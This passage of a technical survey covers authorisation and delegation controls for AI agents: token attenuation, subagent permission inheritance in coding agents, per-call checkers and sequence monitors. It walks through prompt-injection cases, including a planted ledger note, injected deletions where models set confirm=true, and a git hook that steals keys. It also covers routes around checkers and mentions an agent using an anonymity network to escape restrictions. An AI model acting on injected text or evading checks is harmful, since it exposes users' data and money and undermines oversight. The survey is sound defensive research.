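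Madden (2024) describes the same rule for expiry in macaroons used with OAuth, where the earliest expiry date in the token applies. A subagent can therefore shorten its own token's life but not extend it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) objects that this date usually covers the whole token, and proposes a separate date for each permission. For example, an agent might need permission to read a contract for an hour but to send one message only within the next minute.

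Basic macaroons and OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, so anyone who steals a copy can use it. A caveat can tie a macaroon to one network address. Newer designs tie the token to a private key, which the holder must use to sign each request. OAuth's extension for this, DPoP, signs only the web address and the type of request, not the arguments of a tool call. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 design from Cloudflare, therefore requires the harness (the program that runs a model's tool calls) to freeze each request before checking it and send exactly that version. Only a narrow grant limits what a hijacked agent can do with a token it holds legitimately.

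Revocation is the main weakness of tokens that a service can check offline, because the service has no reason to contact anyone who knows a token was cancelled. Birgisson and colleagues list the usual remedies: tokens that expire within seconds, conditions requiring fresh proof, an external revocation list, and authority split across several tokens. All of these require some contact with a server. A macaroon shares its token id with every macaroon derived from it, so blocking the id cancels them all. Cancelling only some of them requires a condition specific to those macaroons. Even with a central table, an action can start just before the cancellation arrives. Bucci, Caballero and Karp call this race unavoidable in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*.

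### Why a list of delegates doesn't limit them

Token exchange can record who is acting for whom. A field called `act` names the current actor, and fields nested inside it name the earlier ones. In the contract example, the formatter might hold this token:

```
user:   Alice
scope:  read contracts, send email
act:    formatter
  act:  orchestrator
```

Every entry in the delegation chain may be true, yet the formatter can still send email when the orchestrator only meant it to fix the layout. The orchestrator may not even have had that permission itself. The chain would look the same because it contains no limits for each step. The token exchange standard tells services to ignore earlier actors when they decide on access, as WorkOS's *AI agents and the multi-hop delegation problem* explains. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) adds that the issuer writes the chain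 alone, without a signature from the agent that delegated the work, so the chain is only as reliable as the issuer. Token exchange enforces attenuation only if the issuer compares the new permissions with the old ones.

Macaroons have the opposite problem. Their caveats limit what the holder can do, but the basic format doesn't record who added each one. An investigator can see that a token allowed only reading, but not which agent added that restriction.

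Prakash's AIP (Agent Identity Protocol), which is built on Biscuit, combines the two. The first block, signed by a person or trusted system, sets the permissions, budget, maximum depth and expiry. Each agent that delegates appends a block signed with its own key. This block names the agent and the recipient, states a purpose, and narrows the permissions. Verification fails if any block allows more than the one before it. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes, and checking a chain of five takes less than a millisecond. In a test with several agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time.

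AIP's code also rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's own test, which covered six categories, such as exceeding the depth limit. The test shows that the code follows its specification, but it is weaker evidence about kinds of attack it didn't include. In a March 2026 talk summarised in *Capability-Based Authorization for AI Agents*, Niyikiza reported a larger effect for Tenuo, a system of signed and key-bound "warrants". Attack success fell from 90% to 0% with no loss of completed tasks. The company ran that test itself, and no public benchmark exists to check the result against.

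Several Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after six months, propose adding enforceable chains to OAuth itself. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) proposes tokens that list permitted tools and arguments and that a holder can narrow offline. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) has a similar aim, while *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on making the record of actors verifiable. When Niyikiza presented the proposal to the OAuth working group, one question was whether the group considered the problem part of its job.

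Adoption of much simpler protections is also poor. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. None required authentication, and a token cannot limit an agent's access to a server that doesn't check it.

### Types of delegation

Ibrahim and Li divide delegation into six types:

| Type | What the agent receives | Example |
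|---|---|---|
| Full | Everything the delegator may do | An assistant with all of Bob's access |
| Scoped | Some of the delegator's actions or resources | Edit proposals but not budgets |
| Conditional | Authority that applies only in certain circumstances | Read mail only on the company network |
| Depth-bounded | Authority that agents can pass on at most K times | With K = 0, no subagents |
| Temporal | Authority for a limited period | One hour |
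| Group | Authority that several people must approve | Two of three managers |

A single grant can combine several of these types. For example, DelegateGuard's grants are both scoped and depth-bounded, and a time limit is one kind of condition. Full delegation gives up least privilege, and adding a condition only limits when the agent has all of Bob's access.

The graph can also enforce some types more fully than others. It handles conditions and time limits directly, by ignoring a delegation whose condition doesn't hold. A depth limit requires a separate relation for every level, which is practical only for small K. For group approval, another trusted program has to count the approvals before anyone adds the delegation to the graph. As in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, the designer has to define when one scope is narrower than another. Ibrahim and Li proved properties of the design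 and measured its speed on synthetic data, but it remains a prototype.

### Does forbidding delegation backfire?

Karp argues in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* that limiting the depth of delegation often makes systems less secure. Suppose someone may query and update a database but has reached the maximum depth, and they want to run a query with a program they don't fully trust. The safe solution is to give the program a token that only allows queries, but the system refuses because that would be another delegation. They may then hand over their own credential, which lets the program update the database in their name. The log also won't show whether the person or the program made a request. If the system prevents credential sharing, the person can still log in and pass on the program's requests.

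Karp bases this on years of consulting and gives no data. Birgisson and colleagues provide some independent support. They observed that people gave LinkedIn their passwords to import an address book, and gave Mint their passwords to collect their financial records. This shows what people do when they can't easily hand over less authority, but it doesn't test depth limits. Bucci and colleagues also list blocked redelegation as a failure, but Karp is one of the three contributors, so this isn't independent support.

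The argument only partly carries over to agents. Under DelegateGuard, a formatter with a depth of zero can't usefully share its capability, because the code checks that the agent making the request is the holder. Silverlock's design goes further and never shows the model the key. Either measure prevents an agent from handing over its credentials, but the formatter can still act as a proxy by accepting another agent's requests and carrying them out under its own grant. The other agent can then do everything the formatter is allowed to do, whereas a sub-grant could have given it less. Agents may also lack the human motive for workarounds, but the AISI incidents, in which one agent used an anonymity network to get past restrictions, are a reason not to rely on that.

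Karp's argument against depth limits is most convincing for delegation between companies. If an issuer allows only three hand-overs, a partner's service may break when the partner adds a security step the issuer doesn't know about. A company that runs the whole workflow can raise its own limit. Depth limits also have uses unrelated to authority, such as stopping agents from starting ever more subagents and running up costs.

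Instead of banning delegation, Karp suggests a "Please do not delegate" notice and recording a reason whenever someone disregards it. A hijacked model will ignore the notice, so this approach is safe only if code enforces attenuation at each step. Even then, every extra subagent is another model that hostile text can reach. For agents, the sensible reading of Karp is that systems should permit narrower sub-grants, log each one, and limit delegation depth mainly to control cost.

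### Cedar policies for OpenClaw subagents

*Delegation as Data*, a March 2026 blog post with published code, demonstrates the server approach on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. It uses Cedar, a policy language whose engine answers each request with allow or deny. Before starting a subagent, the main agent writes a delegation record that lists permitted actions and may also limit file paths, commands and duration. When the subagent makes a tool call, an enforcement program does the following:

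1. It finds the record for the subagent's session.
2. It checks that the record has not expired, which Cedar's policies can't do because they don't read the clock.
3. It checks that the requested action is on the record's list.
4. It adds the record's limits to the request.
5. It sends the request to Cedar, marked as coming from a subagent.

Cedar then applies its usual policies, including rules that compare the path or command with the limits in the record. The main agent supplies data and never writes policy, so a badly written record can't change the rules for other agents. Marking subagents as a separate type also keeps rules meant for the main agent from accidentally applying to them.

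The post says the main agent cannot delegate authority it lacks. But none of the five steps compares the record with the main agent's own permissions, so either the fixed policies or a check when the agent creates the record must enforce this limit. Within it, the main agent decides how much authority to hand over, usually guided by its prompt, so a prompt injection could still make the record broader than necessary. The post describes leaving this choice to the agent as a deliberate simplification and notes that a regulated company might want a person to approve the scope. The demonstration also works only where one policy server covers every agent.

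### Cloudflare's credentials for each task

Silverlock's Agent Access Model, a reference architecture rather than a product, issues a new credential for every task. A person writes a template for each kind of task. At the start of a run, code intersects the template with the permissions of the user and the agent service, then applies the data owner's rules. The result is the task's ceiling. Nobody can raise it during the run, so work that needs more authority has to start as a new task. The agent receives a credential that expires no later than the task ends, and the harness keeps the matching key.

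In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary. Its ten-minute ceiling covers the report, the two ledgers, a support form at the processor, and one message to the finance channel. The policy classes the report as protected, so the harness withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has removed access to the processor and the support form. One ledger contains a planted note asking the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. If the agent tries, both the harness and the network block the request, even though the original ceiling included the form.

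A fixed sub-grant could not do this, because the agent needs the support form at the start but should lose access to it after reading protected data. The finance channel stays open, so the harness accepts only a status and some totals in a fixed format as the final message, with no free text. Silverlock published no test results, and the design depends on all traffic passing through the harness or the controlled network.

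It also assumes that each task has a single source of authority. Suppose an agent in a team channel works for both Alice, who is allowed to see revenue figures, and Bob, who isn't. If the agent uses Alice's rights, it could leak the figures to Bob, but if it uses only the rights they share, it is less useful to Alice. Silverlock doesn't know of any widely deployed system that solves this from start to finish.

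### Subagent permissions in coding agents

Many people already use subagents in coding agents, whose rules for granting authority are looser than attenuation. Tool lists and sandboxes determine what an agent can do, and approval modes determine when it has to ask a person. These two kinds of setting can have quite different effects on the same subagent.

Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for Claude Code, explains how a user defines a subagent in a file with its own tool list and approval mode. The tool list works as a real restriction. A reviewer with only reading and searching tools can't edit files in any mode. The approval mode is less dependable, because the main conversation's mode can override it:

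| Main conversation | Subagent's file | Subagent runs in |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass (no approval prompts) | Plan (read-only) | Bypass |
| Accept edits without asking | Ask first | Accept edits |
| Plan | Accept edits | Plan |
| Ask first | Accept edits | Accept edits |
| Ask first | Bypass | Ask first |

In the first two rows the subagent never exceeds its parent, so attenuation holds, but the user's attempt to restrict the subagent fails. Anthropic warns that subagents that inherit bypass mode get "full, autonomous system access without any approval prompts". In the fourth row the subagent has more freedom than its parent, because it can edit files without asking. The refusal in the last row requires version 2.1.267 or later, which suggests that earlier versions let a subagent's file turn off prompts that the main conversation still had.

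A subagent's file can also connect it to tool servers that the main conversation doesn't have, such as one that controls a browser. Anthropic suggests this partly to keep long tool descriptions out of the main context. A parent with no browser can therefore start a child that has one and tell it what to do. The child's grant comes from the file and the user who trusted that file, not from the parent. That may be reasonable when a person wrote the file, but Claude can write these files too, and a running session usually picks up changes within seconds.

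Small mistakes can remove a restriction without any warning in the session. Claude Code ignores fields it doesn't recognise, so misspelling the name of the field that lists forbidden tools leaves the subagent with all the tools it would normally inherit. This is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults. A list of permitted tools is safer, because if every name on it is wrong, the subagent usually fails to start.

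The documentation has also been wrong about inheritance. It said that subagents started by workflows, a feature for running many at once, always used accept-edits mode, whatever the session's mode. PromptArmor's *Claude Dynamic Workflows Inaccurate Permissions Docs* (June 2026) reported that in version 2.1.168 these subagents inherited the session's mode, including bypass. PromptArmor sells monitoring for this kind of risk, but its claim is specific and easy to check. The error matters because a single run can include up to a thousand copies of the agent, according to Soldani's *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

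OpenAI's Codex has a similar override. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, subagents inherit the parent's sandbox, and a user can mark a particular subagent as read-only. But Codex also reapplies the user's choices from the session, even if the subagent's file sets something else. Those choices can include `--yolo`, which turns off approvals and the sandbox, so a reviewer subagent marked read-only may still be able to write. By default, subagents can't start further subagents. OpenAI gives cost and predictability, not security, as the reasons for this limit.

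According to OpenAI's page, Codex starts subagents only when the user asks. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026) describes a newer optional mode in which Codex can start them whenever it judges delegation useful, still under the parent's sandbox. In that mode, subagents the user never requested inherit the parent's permissions. Most other subagents probably do too, since a study of 2,926 code repositories by Galster and colleagues, cited in *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), found that developers rarely configure subagents at all.

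A user who needs a firm limit should therefore set it for the whole session. In Claude Code, a rule in the main settings that denies a command also applies to every subagent, and administrators can disable bypass mode in managed settings that users can't override. A session-wide limit also restricts the main agent, even when only one subagent needed the restriction.

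## How fixed code checks each action

A grant limits an agent only if code checks every tool call against it before the call takes effect. That check depends on the steps around it, from reading the model's output to running the tool.

### The path of a tool call

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, follow one call through their enforcement layer. A user wants the public fields of a private report sent to Alice, once. The agent has read the report, run a trusted function called Sanitize that keeps only approved fields, and looked up Alice's address in the company directory. It now proposes `Send(body=s, recipient=a)`. From there, the call goes through these steps:

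1. **Parsing.** Code turns the model's output into a tool name and named arguments, and rejects anything that doesn't fit the tool's format.
2. **Resolving arguments.** The letters s and a are handles, or names for stored values. Code looks up each value with its labels and its source, so the agent can't submit the private report and call it the public summary.
3. **Finding the grant.** Agenra keeps two lists, one of the user's permissions and one of the application's limits. Both allow one message to the address that the directory returned.
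4. **Testing.** Code checks that the body is public and came from Sanitize, that the recipient matches the directory's address, and that both lists still have a message left.
5. **Charging.** Code deducts the message from both lists before the mail tool runs. A failed attempt still counts, because the message may have gone out anyway.
6. **Executing.** The mail tool sends the message.
7. **Recording.** Code stores the result with its labels and source, gives the agent a new handle, and logs the decision.

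In step 4, Tran-Truong and colleagues' DelegateGuard compares holder, purpose, operation, labels and destination. After a refusal, KAIJU hides the reason from the agent, while DelegateGuard returns it so that an honest agent can correct its request.

### Exposing a tool and authorising a call

Many agent frameworks leave out step 4. They control which tools the model can see, then run any well-formed call it writes. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) calls this control over visible tools capability gating ("capability" here means an available tool, not an unforgeable token). Per-call authorisation separately decides whether the agent may make this call with these values. A support agent needs a refund tool, but it should not be able to refund arbitrary amounts to arbitrary accounts. Checking the format doesn't prevent this, because an attacker's account number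 is as well formed as a customer's.

A confirmation argument doesn't help either if the model can fill it in. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, built a deletion tool that refused to run without `confirm=true` and planted an instruction to delete the user's tax records. When the planted text did not mention the argument, the models tried the deletion 169 times and succeeded 127 times by setting the argument themselves.

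Mellafe Zuvic audited the public source code of three sets of developer tools to see whether anything checks argument values before a call runs:

| | What it controls by default | What happens to the model's values |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain and LangGraph | Which tools exist, and usually the format of their input | The dispatcher finds the tool by name and runs it with them |
| LlamaIndex | Which tools exist | The dispatcher passes them to the tool |
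| Stripe Agent Toolkit | Which payment operations exist, and what the Stripe key permits | The toolkit forwards amounts, customers and payment references |

None has a mandatory check on values by default. Developers can add human approval in LangChain and LlamaIndex, and Stripe's own servers may apply checks that the audit could not detect. Mellafe Zuvic therefore presents the finding as a gap that application developers have to fill rather than a vulnerability in any one product.

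Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, reached a similar result for LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen. They ran the LangGraph scenario and inspected the code of the other two frameworks. Both researchers work for a company that sells access control for agents, but the two audits agree on LangGraph, and the code is public.

### ScopeGate's five checks

Mellafe Zuvic's own checker, ScopeGate, sits between the model and the tools. Suppose a shop lets its support agent issue refunds of up to $100 to verified customers, and a customer is owed $40. The agent's call goes through five checks:

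| Check | Condition | The $40 refund | A call that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | `issue_refund` is on the list | A misspelt or newly discovered tool |
| Authorisation | Each restricted argument has a permitted value | The customer's account is on the list | The same refund to `acct_ATTACKER_999` |
| Money ceiling | The amount is a finite number between zero and the ceiling | 40 is below 100 | A refund of $5,000 |
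| Protection against repeats | Trusted code has supplied a key that identifies this payment | The key is present | A call without a key |
| Default denial | Every check passed without an error | The refund goes ahead | An argument that makes a check crash |

These checks still allow some wrong payments. A $100 refund to the right customer passes even if the shop owes only $40. Fifty separate $100 refunds also pass, because the ceiling applies to each call. Stopping them requires a record of earlier actions. The repeat check confirms only that a key is present, so the payment service must still detect reused keys, and trusted code must not issue a new key for a retry.

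Mellafe Zuvic also requires that no part of the policy come from a model, even in a draft written before deployment. That would rule out Conseca and Progent, whose policies come from models. The requirement also means a new customer can get a refund only once the account has been added to the list from the shop's own records.

In a test with simulated payments, LangChain's default code changed a merchant's payout account to the attacker's, but ScopeGate refused the identical call. ScopeGate also refused all 48 calls in a prepared set that used tricks such as invisible characters in account numbers. In another test, a model acting as the attacker had 40 attempts and was given the reason for each refusal. ScopeGate refused all 29 unauthorised calls the model made. These results show that the code follows its policy, but they provide little evidence of how much legitimate work it would block,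 because the main test of that had only ten harmless calls.

A companion benchmark gives a rough idea of how often the checks would need to block a forbidden action. When injected text presented a forbidden action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it in 60.3% of cases on average, and 15 flagship models in 18.9%.

### A capability for each request

ScopeGate returns yes or no for each call. AgentCap, the system in *AGENTCAP*, instead issues a signed capability for the call, and a separate gateway verifies it before the tool runs. In AgentCap's sample banking policy, a capability to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The agent must first have obtained a capability to read the account balance. It must also choose a purpose, such as paying a bill, from a short list, but a hijacked model can state a false purpose, as in DelegateGuard.

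The policy also marks the recipient as a protected argument. AgentCap records where each value appeared, whether in the user's request, trusted fields or untrusted content. It blocks a payment if the recipient appeared only in untrusted content, such as an injected transaction record. If the user's request also contains that account number, the payment can go ahead.

The tests used all of AgentDojo and the 1,054 attacks in InjecAgent, another benchmark of injection attacks:

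| | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, AgentCap | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under attack, AgentCap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 69.92% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 69.92% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. On InjecAgent the losses were 3.9 and 2.0 points.

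The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o asked only for text in the answer, used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or arrived through a field that nobody had labelled untrusted. The policies depended on the set of tools, not the model, so the same gaps were probably open with GPT-5.4, though no attack happened to succeed through them. An attacker who looked for gaps might succeed more often, but *AGENTCAP* leaves such tests to future work.

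AgentCap roughly matched Progent's attack success rate with GPT-4o and completed more tasks when there was no attack (78.35% compared with 68.04%). But the comparison favours AgentCap because its developers wrote each policy by hand after reading the benchmark's tool and task descriptions, while Progent had a model write policies as it went.

### Evidence for each argument

When a user asks the agent to pay a bill and the account number appears only in the bill, the payment fails under AgentCap's rule unless the policy treats the bill as trusted. *TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) handles this by specifying beforehand which document may supply which argument.

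Before the agent reads any outside content, a model writes a contract from the user's request and the tool descriptions. The contract lists permitted actions and required steps, and names an acceptable source for each important argument. For the bill, it might require the recipient to come from a particular file and the amount to be calculated from that file. Code checks the contract for consistency and then enforces it. The agent can use values from other sources in its reasoning, but the code won't accept them as the recipient or amount of a payment.

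When the agent proposes the payment, the code gives one of four answers:

- **Allow** means that the payment fits the current step and every important argument has acceptable evidence.
- **Proof gap** means that the payment fits but some evidence is missing, so the agent can look for it and try again.
- **Step up** withholds the call until the user logs in again and approves the exact arguments. It applies when untrusted text in the payload looks dangerous.
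- **Deny** covers everything else.

An allowed call gets a certificate that records the tool, the exact arguments and the evidence for them. The code uses up the certificate when it sends the call to the tool, so even a retry after a failed payment needs a new decision. The code compares the tool's result with the certificate before it marks the step as complete.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the defence on, none of the 949 attacks in AgentDojo or the 400 in the ASB benchmark succeeded. Without a defence, 9.64% succeeded on AgentDojo and 85% on ASB. The defence lowered utility without an attack from 85.28% to 80.71% on AgentDojo and from 84.00% to 80.50% on ASB. But AgentDojo barely tests the evidence check, since attack success rose only to 0.76% when Liao and colleagues turned off the checks made during the task. In a more direct test, they sent 82 bad requests straight to the checker, which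 refused all of them. With those checks off, it refused 11.4%.

Liao and colleagues then wrote 100 attacks using full knowledge of the design, and two succeeded. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill in which the attacker had changed the account number and amount. The evidence came from the right file, so the code approved the payment. TraceGrant can establish where a value came from but not whether it is true, and CaMeL's tags have the same limit.

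In the other case, the user asked the agent to adjust a rent payment according to a landlord's notice. The contract required evidence for the transaction number and the amount, but not for the recipient, because that argument was optional in the tool. The attacker's notice supplied a new recipient, and the payment went to them. Two annotators wrote reference contracts for all 97 AgentDojo tasks, and Liao and colleagues found no generated contract more permissive than its reference. This suggests that the human-written contract for this task didn't require evidence for the recipient either.

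### Paths around the checker

All of these systems assume that every action passes through the checker. To test this assumption, the reference implementation in *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining agent controls, includes a second route to a tool that bypasses the checker. The forbidden action succeeds on that route, even though every check on the normal route works correctly.

A coding agent with a shell has many such routes. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) describes an agent that sets up a code repository by following a guide from the web. One step in the guide is to add a hook, a script that Git runs at every commit. A program that checks the agent's tool calls finds only a file write and a later commit, both of which are normal. The hook then tries to send the user's private key to the attacker, but this doesn't appear in any tool call.

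Kairos closes this route by running the whole agent in a small virtual machine and checking every file change and network request that leaves it, whether it comes from a script or a tool. This adds about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 per network request. However, the checker has less information about what each action means, because a payment and a search may both look like web requests. It also can't recognise a secret that the agent has deliberately encoded. Hempel and colleagues therefore guarantee only that nothing leaves the virtual machine without a decision, not that the decision is correct.

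### Honest tool metadata

The policy must also describe each tool accurately. If it treats a tool as read-only and the tool deletes files, the code will allow the deletion. In MCP, the server that provides the tools also describes them. According to *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), the typical application offers the model every tool on the server's list, including any that the server adds later. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, says that the protocol has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged since someone approved it. An application can store a hash (a short fingerprint) of each approved description and compare it with the current description's hash on every connection. This detects a changed description, but not a change to the tool's code that leaves the description the same.

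MCP also lets a server annotate a tool as read-only or destructive. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on only 325 of 1,856 tools. Under the protocol, applications should not trust these annotations unless they trust the server.

To measure what wrong annotations could do, Yao and colleagues paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications. In 60.7% of pairs, weighted to represent the wider set of tools, the tool would run without human approval under default settings. If every application asked for approval unless an annotation marked the tool as safe, that share would fall to 5.4%, made up of destructive tools whose annotations appear to mark them as safe. The true share is probably higher, because the automated search behind the sample missed most destructive tools.

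### Changes between check and execution

Even a correct decision can be out of date by the time the tool runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined 66 agent tasks with at least two dependent steps and found that 56 could contain this flaw. For example, an agent might read a calendar and later book a slot that it assumes is still free. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the defences in *Mind the Gap*, which include rewriting prompts and monitoring for changes, reduced the flaw from 12% of executed runs to 8%.

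*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for flaws since fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval. For example, an OpenClaw user could approve the command `sh ./script.sh`, and the agent would run it even if someone had rewritten the script since. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product did. One product, for instance, left out some of a command's arguments when it showed the command to the user.

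The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) ties each approval to the exact call by storing a hash of the complete call, so changing any argument cancels the approval. This would stop the hidden arguments only if the user saw everything that went into the hash. It would not stop the rewritten script, because the command stays the same.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is to have the service that makes the change recheck the approval in the same indivisible step. To test this, Santos-Grueiro took three customer service tasks from the benchmark τ-bench and withdrew the agent's permission just before its first change. Without the final check, four of the five models made the forbidden change in every run and received full marks on the benchmark. With the check, no forbidden change went through.

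The final check is harder when one service holds the approval and another makes the change. In that case, Santos-Grueiro's approval service issues a permit for one exact change, which the other service can use once before it expires. If the user withdraws the approval after the permit is issued, the other service can still use the permit until it expires.

### Errors in the checking code

An early version of ScopeGate had a bug in its money ceiling. The code refused an amount if it was greater than the ceiling. Every greater-than comparison with the special value NaN ("not a number") is false, so the code let a payment of NaN dollars through. The corrected version requires the amount to be a finite number within the range, which applies Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults to a single value.

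Formal proofs can rule out many such mistakes. Agenra's core and the checks that Eisenach and colleagues wrote for L3M both run code with properties proved in Lean. Both still depend on unproved parts. In Agenra, Python code translates the policy and passes calls to the core, and the proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time.

Correct code also enforces an incomplete policy exactly as written. If the developer in the report example forgets the rule about Sanitize, the agent can send Alice any text with a public label, not only the fields the user wanted her to have.

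### The cost of denying by default

Denying by default blocks legitimate work that nobody anticipated, and how much it blocks depends heavily on how well the policy fits the tasks. AgentCap and TraceGrant, which have rules for particular tools or tasks, lost between 3 and 7 points of utility on AgentDojo. Kairos uses a more general policy that lists trusted sources and permitted destinations. When Hempel and colleagues made it refuse every action the policy did not clearly allow, it completed 42.7% of AgentDojo's tasks with no attack present, compared with 82.7% for an undefended agent. Kairos normally sends these doubtful cases to a model or a person.

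Asking the user about every doubtful call creates a different problem. Under the change Yao and colleagues considered, applications would also ask before calling most harmless tools. Among tools that had looked destructive but were not, the share of pairs in which the user is asked would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. Yan's participants already approved many out-of-scope actions when asked, and extra questions may make each answer less careful.

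A mistaken refusal can also affect later calls. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score that starts at 0.8 and falls by 30% after every refusal. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so if the policy wrongly refuses an agent's first request, the score drops to 0.56 and the agent can't make any payments. Each normal action then closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would need 79 normal actions before it could pay anyone.

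## Checking sequences of actions and changes of plan

Code that approves each tool call separately can approve every step of a sequence whose overall effect nobody permitted. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that has to diagnose a failed deployment. It may select a version of the software that nobody has reviewed, record a review, and route production traffic to the selected version. It must not send real users to unreviewed code. Two of its possible runs are:

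```
allowed:  select unreviewed code -> record review -> route traffic
refused:  select unreviewed code -> route traffic
```

Both runs end with the same call under the same grant. A checker that examines only this call must allow both or block both, so it either exposes users to unreviewed code or blocks the legitimate deployment. Checking the final state would catch the bad run, but only after users had reached the new code. The enforcement layer therefore needs a record of what the agent has already done.

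### Rules about earlier actions

Policies in *Sapien* (2026), a policy engine for agents, describe whole sequences of calls in an extended form of regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. Code allows a call only if adding it to the history gives the beginning of a permitted sequence. A policy for the deployment would allow "record review", but not "route", as the next call after "select".

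*LEANGUARD* (2026) lets conditions on tool calls refer to the past through three operators. PREVIOUS means that something held at the preceding relevant event, ONCE that a matching event happened at some earlier time, and SINCE that a condition has held continuously since an earlier event. If the rule for sending users to a version only uses ONCE to require a review, the agent can get one version reviewed, select another, and send users to that one. A rule with SINCE can prevent this by requiring that the agent has selected no new version since the review. Proofs in Lean show that the code evaluates these rules correctly for every history.

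Evaluating a rule correctly doesn't help if the history lacks the facts the rule needs. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded agent runs through an existing monitor. They wrote five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data or moving money. On AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of runs without an attack. On banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of runs without an attack. AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so a rule against unapproved payments flagged every payment.

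Rules that check where a payee came from were better at separating attacks from normal work, but an attacker can write to parts of the history. One planted line defeated a simple version of such a rule in 94% to 99% of the runs the rule would otherwise have flagged. Kekatos and colleagues fixed this by tying each payee to the specific lookup that returned it.

Even a complete and accurate history of one run can't reveal every violation. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that is allowed to tell others when its user is free but not why the user is busy. Suppose it offers Tuesday when Monday's appointment is an ordinary meeting, and Thursday when Monday's appointment is a confidential job interview. The user is free on both days, so either reply is allowed by itself. Only comparing the two runs shows that the reply depends on why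 the user is busy.

Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor which examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm will catch none of these violations, and none of the six guardrails they surveyed compares runs. A monitor could block every reply once the assistant had read the reasons, but it would then block harmless replies too. In this example, a narrower grant would be a simpler solution. If the calendar tool returned only free and busy times, the assistant would have no secret to leak.

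Many other violations are visible within a single run. In a live test, an agent built on an open-weight model broke a consent rule in 22 of 60 runs by taking steps that were each permitted. A guard that tracked the combination of steps eliminated these failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed none of the types of violation tested.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

Dangerous combinations of actions can also span several agents, for instance when one subagent reads a confidential document and another emails an outsider. Muruaga's Agentic Principal Chain (APC) addresses this by keeping one history for the whole session and passing a list of forbidden combinations down the chain of agents.

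Each agent has a scope S = (R, A, D, X), consisting of the resources it may use, the types of action it may take, the classes of data it may handle, and the combinations of actions it must avoid. When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to a role with scope S₂, code computes the new scope as

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

The first three parts can only shrink, as in the subset rule that Tran-Truong and colleagues apply to sub-grants, while the list of prohibitions can only grow. For example, if the orchestrator must not combine reading with external sending, and the subagent's role must not combine reading with deleting, both prohibitions apply to the subagent.

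APC also sets six budgets, for delegation depth, potential damage, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains, and computing cost. Like the monitor in *Trident*, which keeps a running total of how much untrusted content has influenced a plan, APC counts across calls. For potential damage, an administrator gives each resource a score between 0 and 1, written blast(r). An agent pᵢ with ceiling βᵢ, in a chain that has already used uᵢ, can reach

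BR(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βᵢ − uᵢ}.

Muruaga's sample scores are 0.14 for a calendar entry, 0.40 for a shared team document and 0.72 for a customer record. By default, each delegation multiplies the ceiling by 0.7, so if the user starts with 1.0, the orchestrator gets 0.7 and its subagent 0.49. If the orchestrator changes a calendar entry before delegating, it has 0.56 left, which is enough for the team document, but the subagent has 0.35 and can reach only the calendar.

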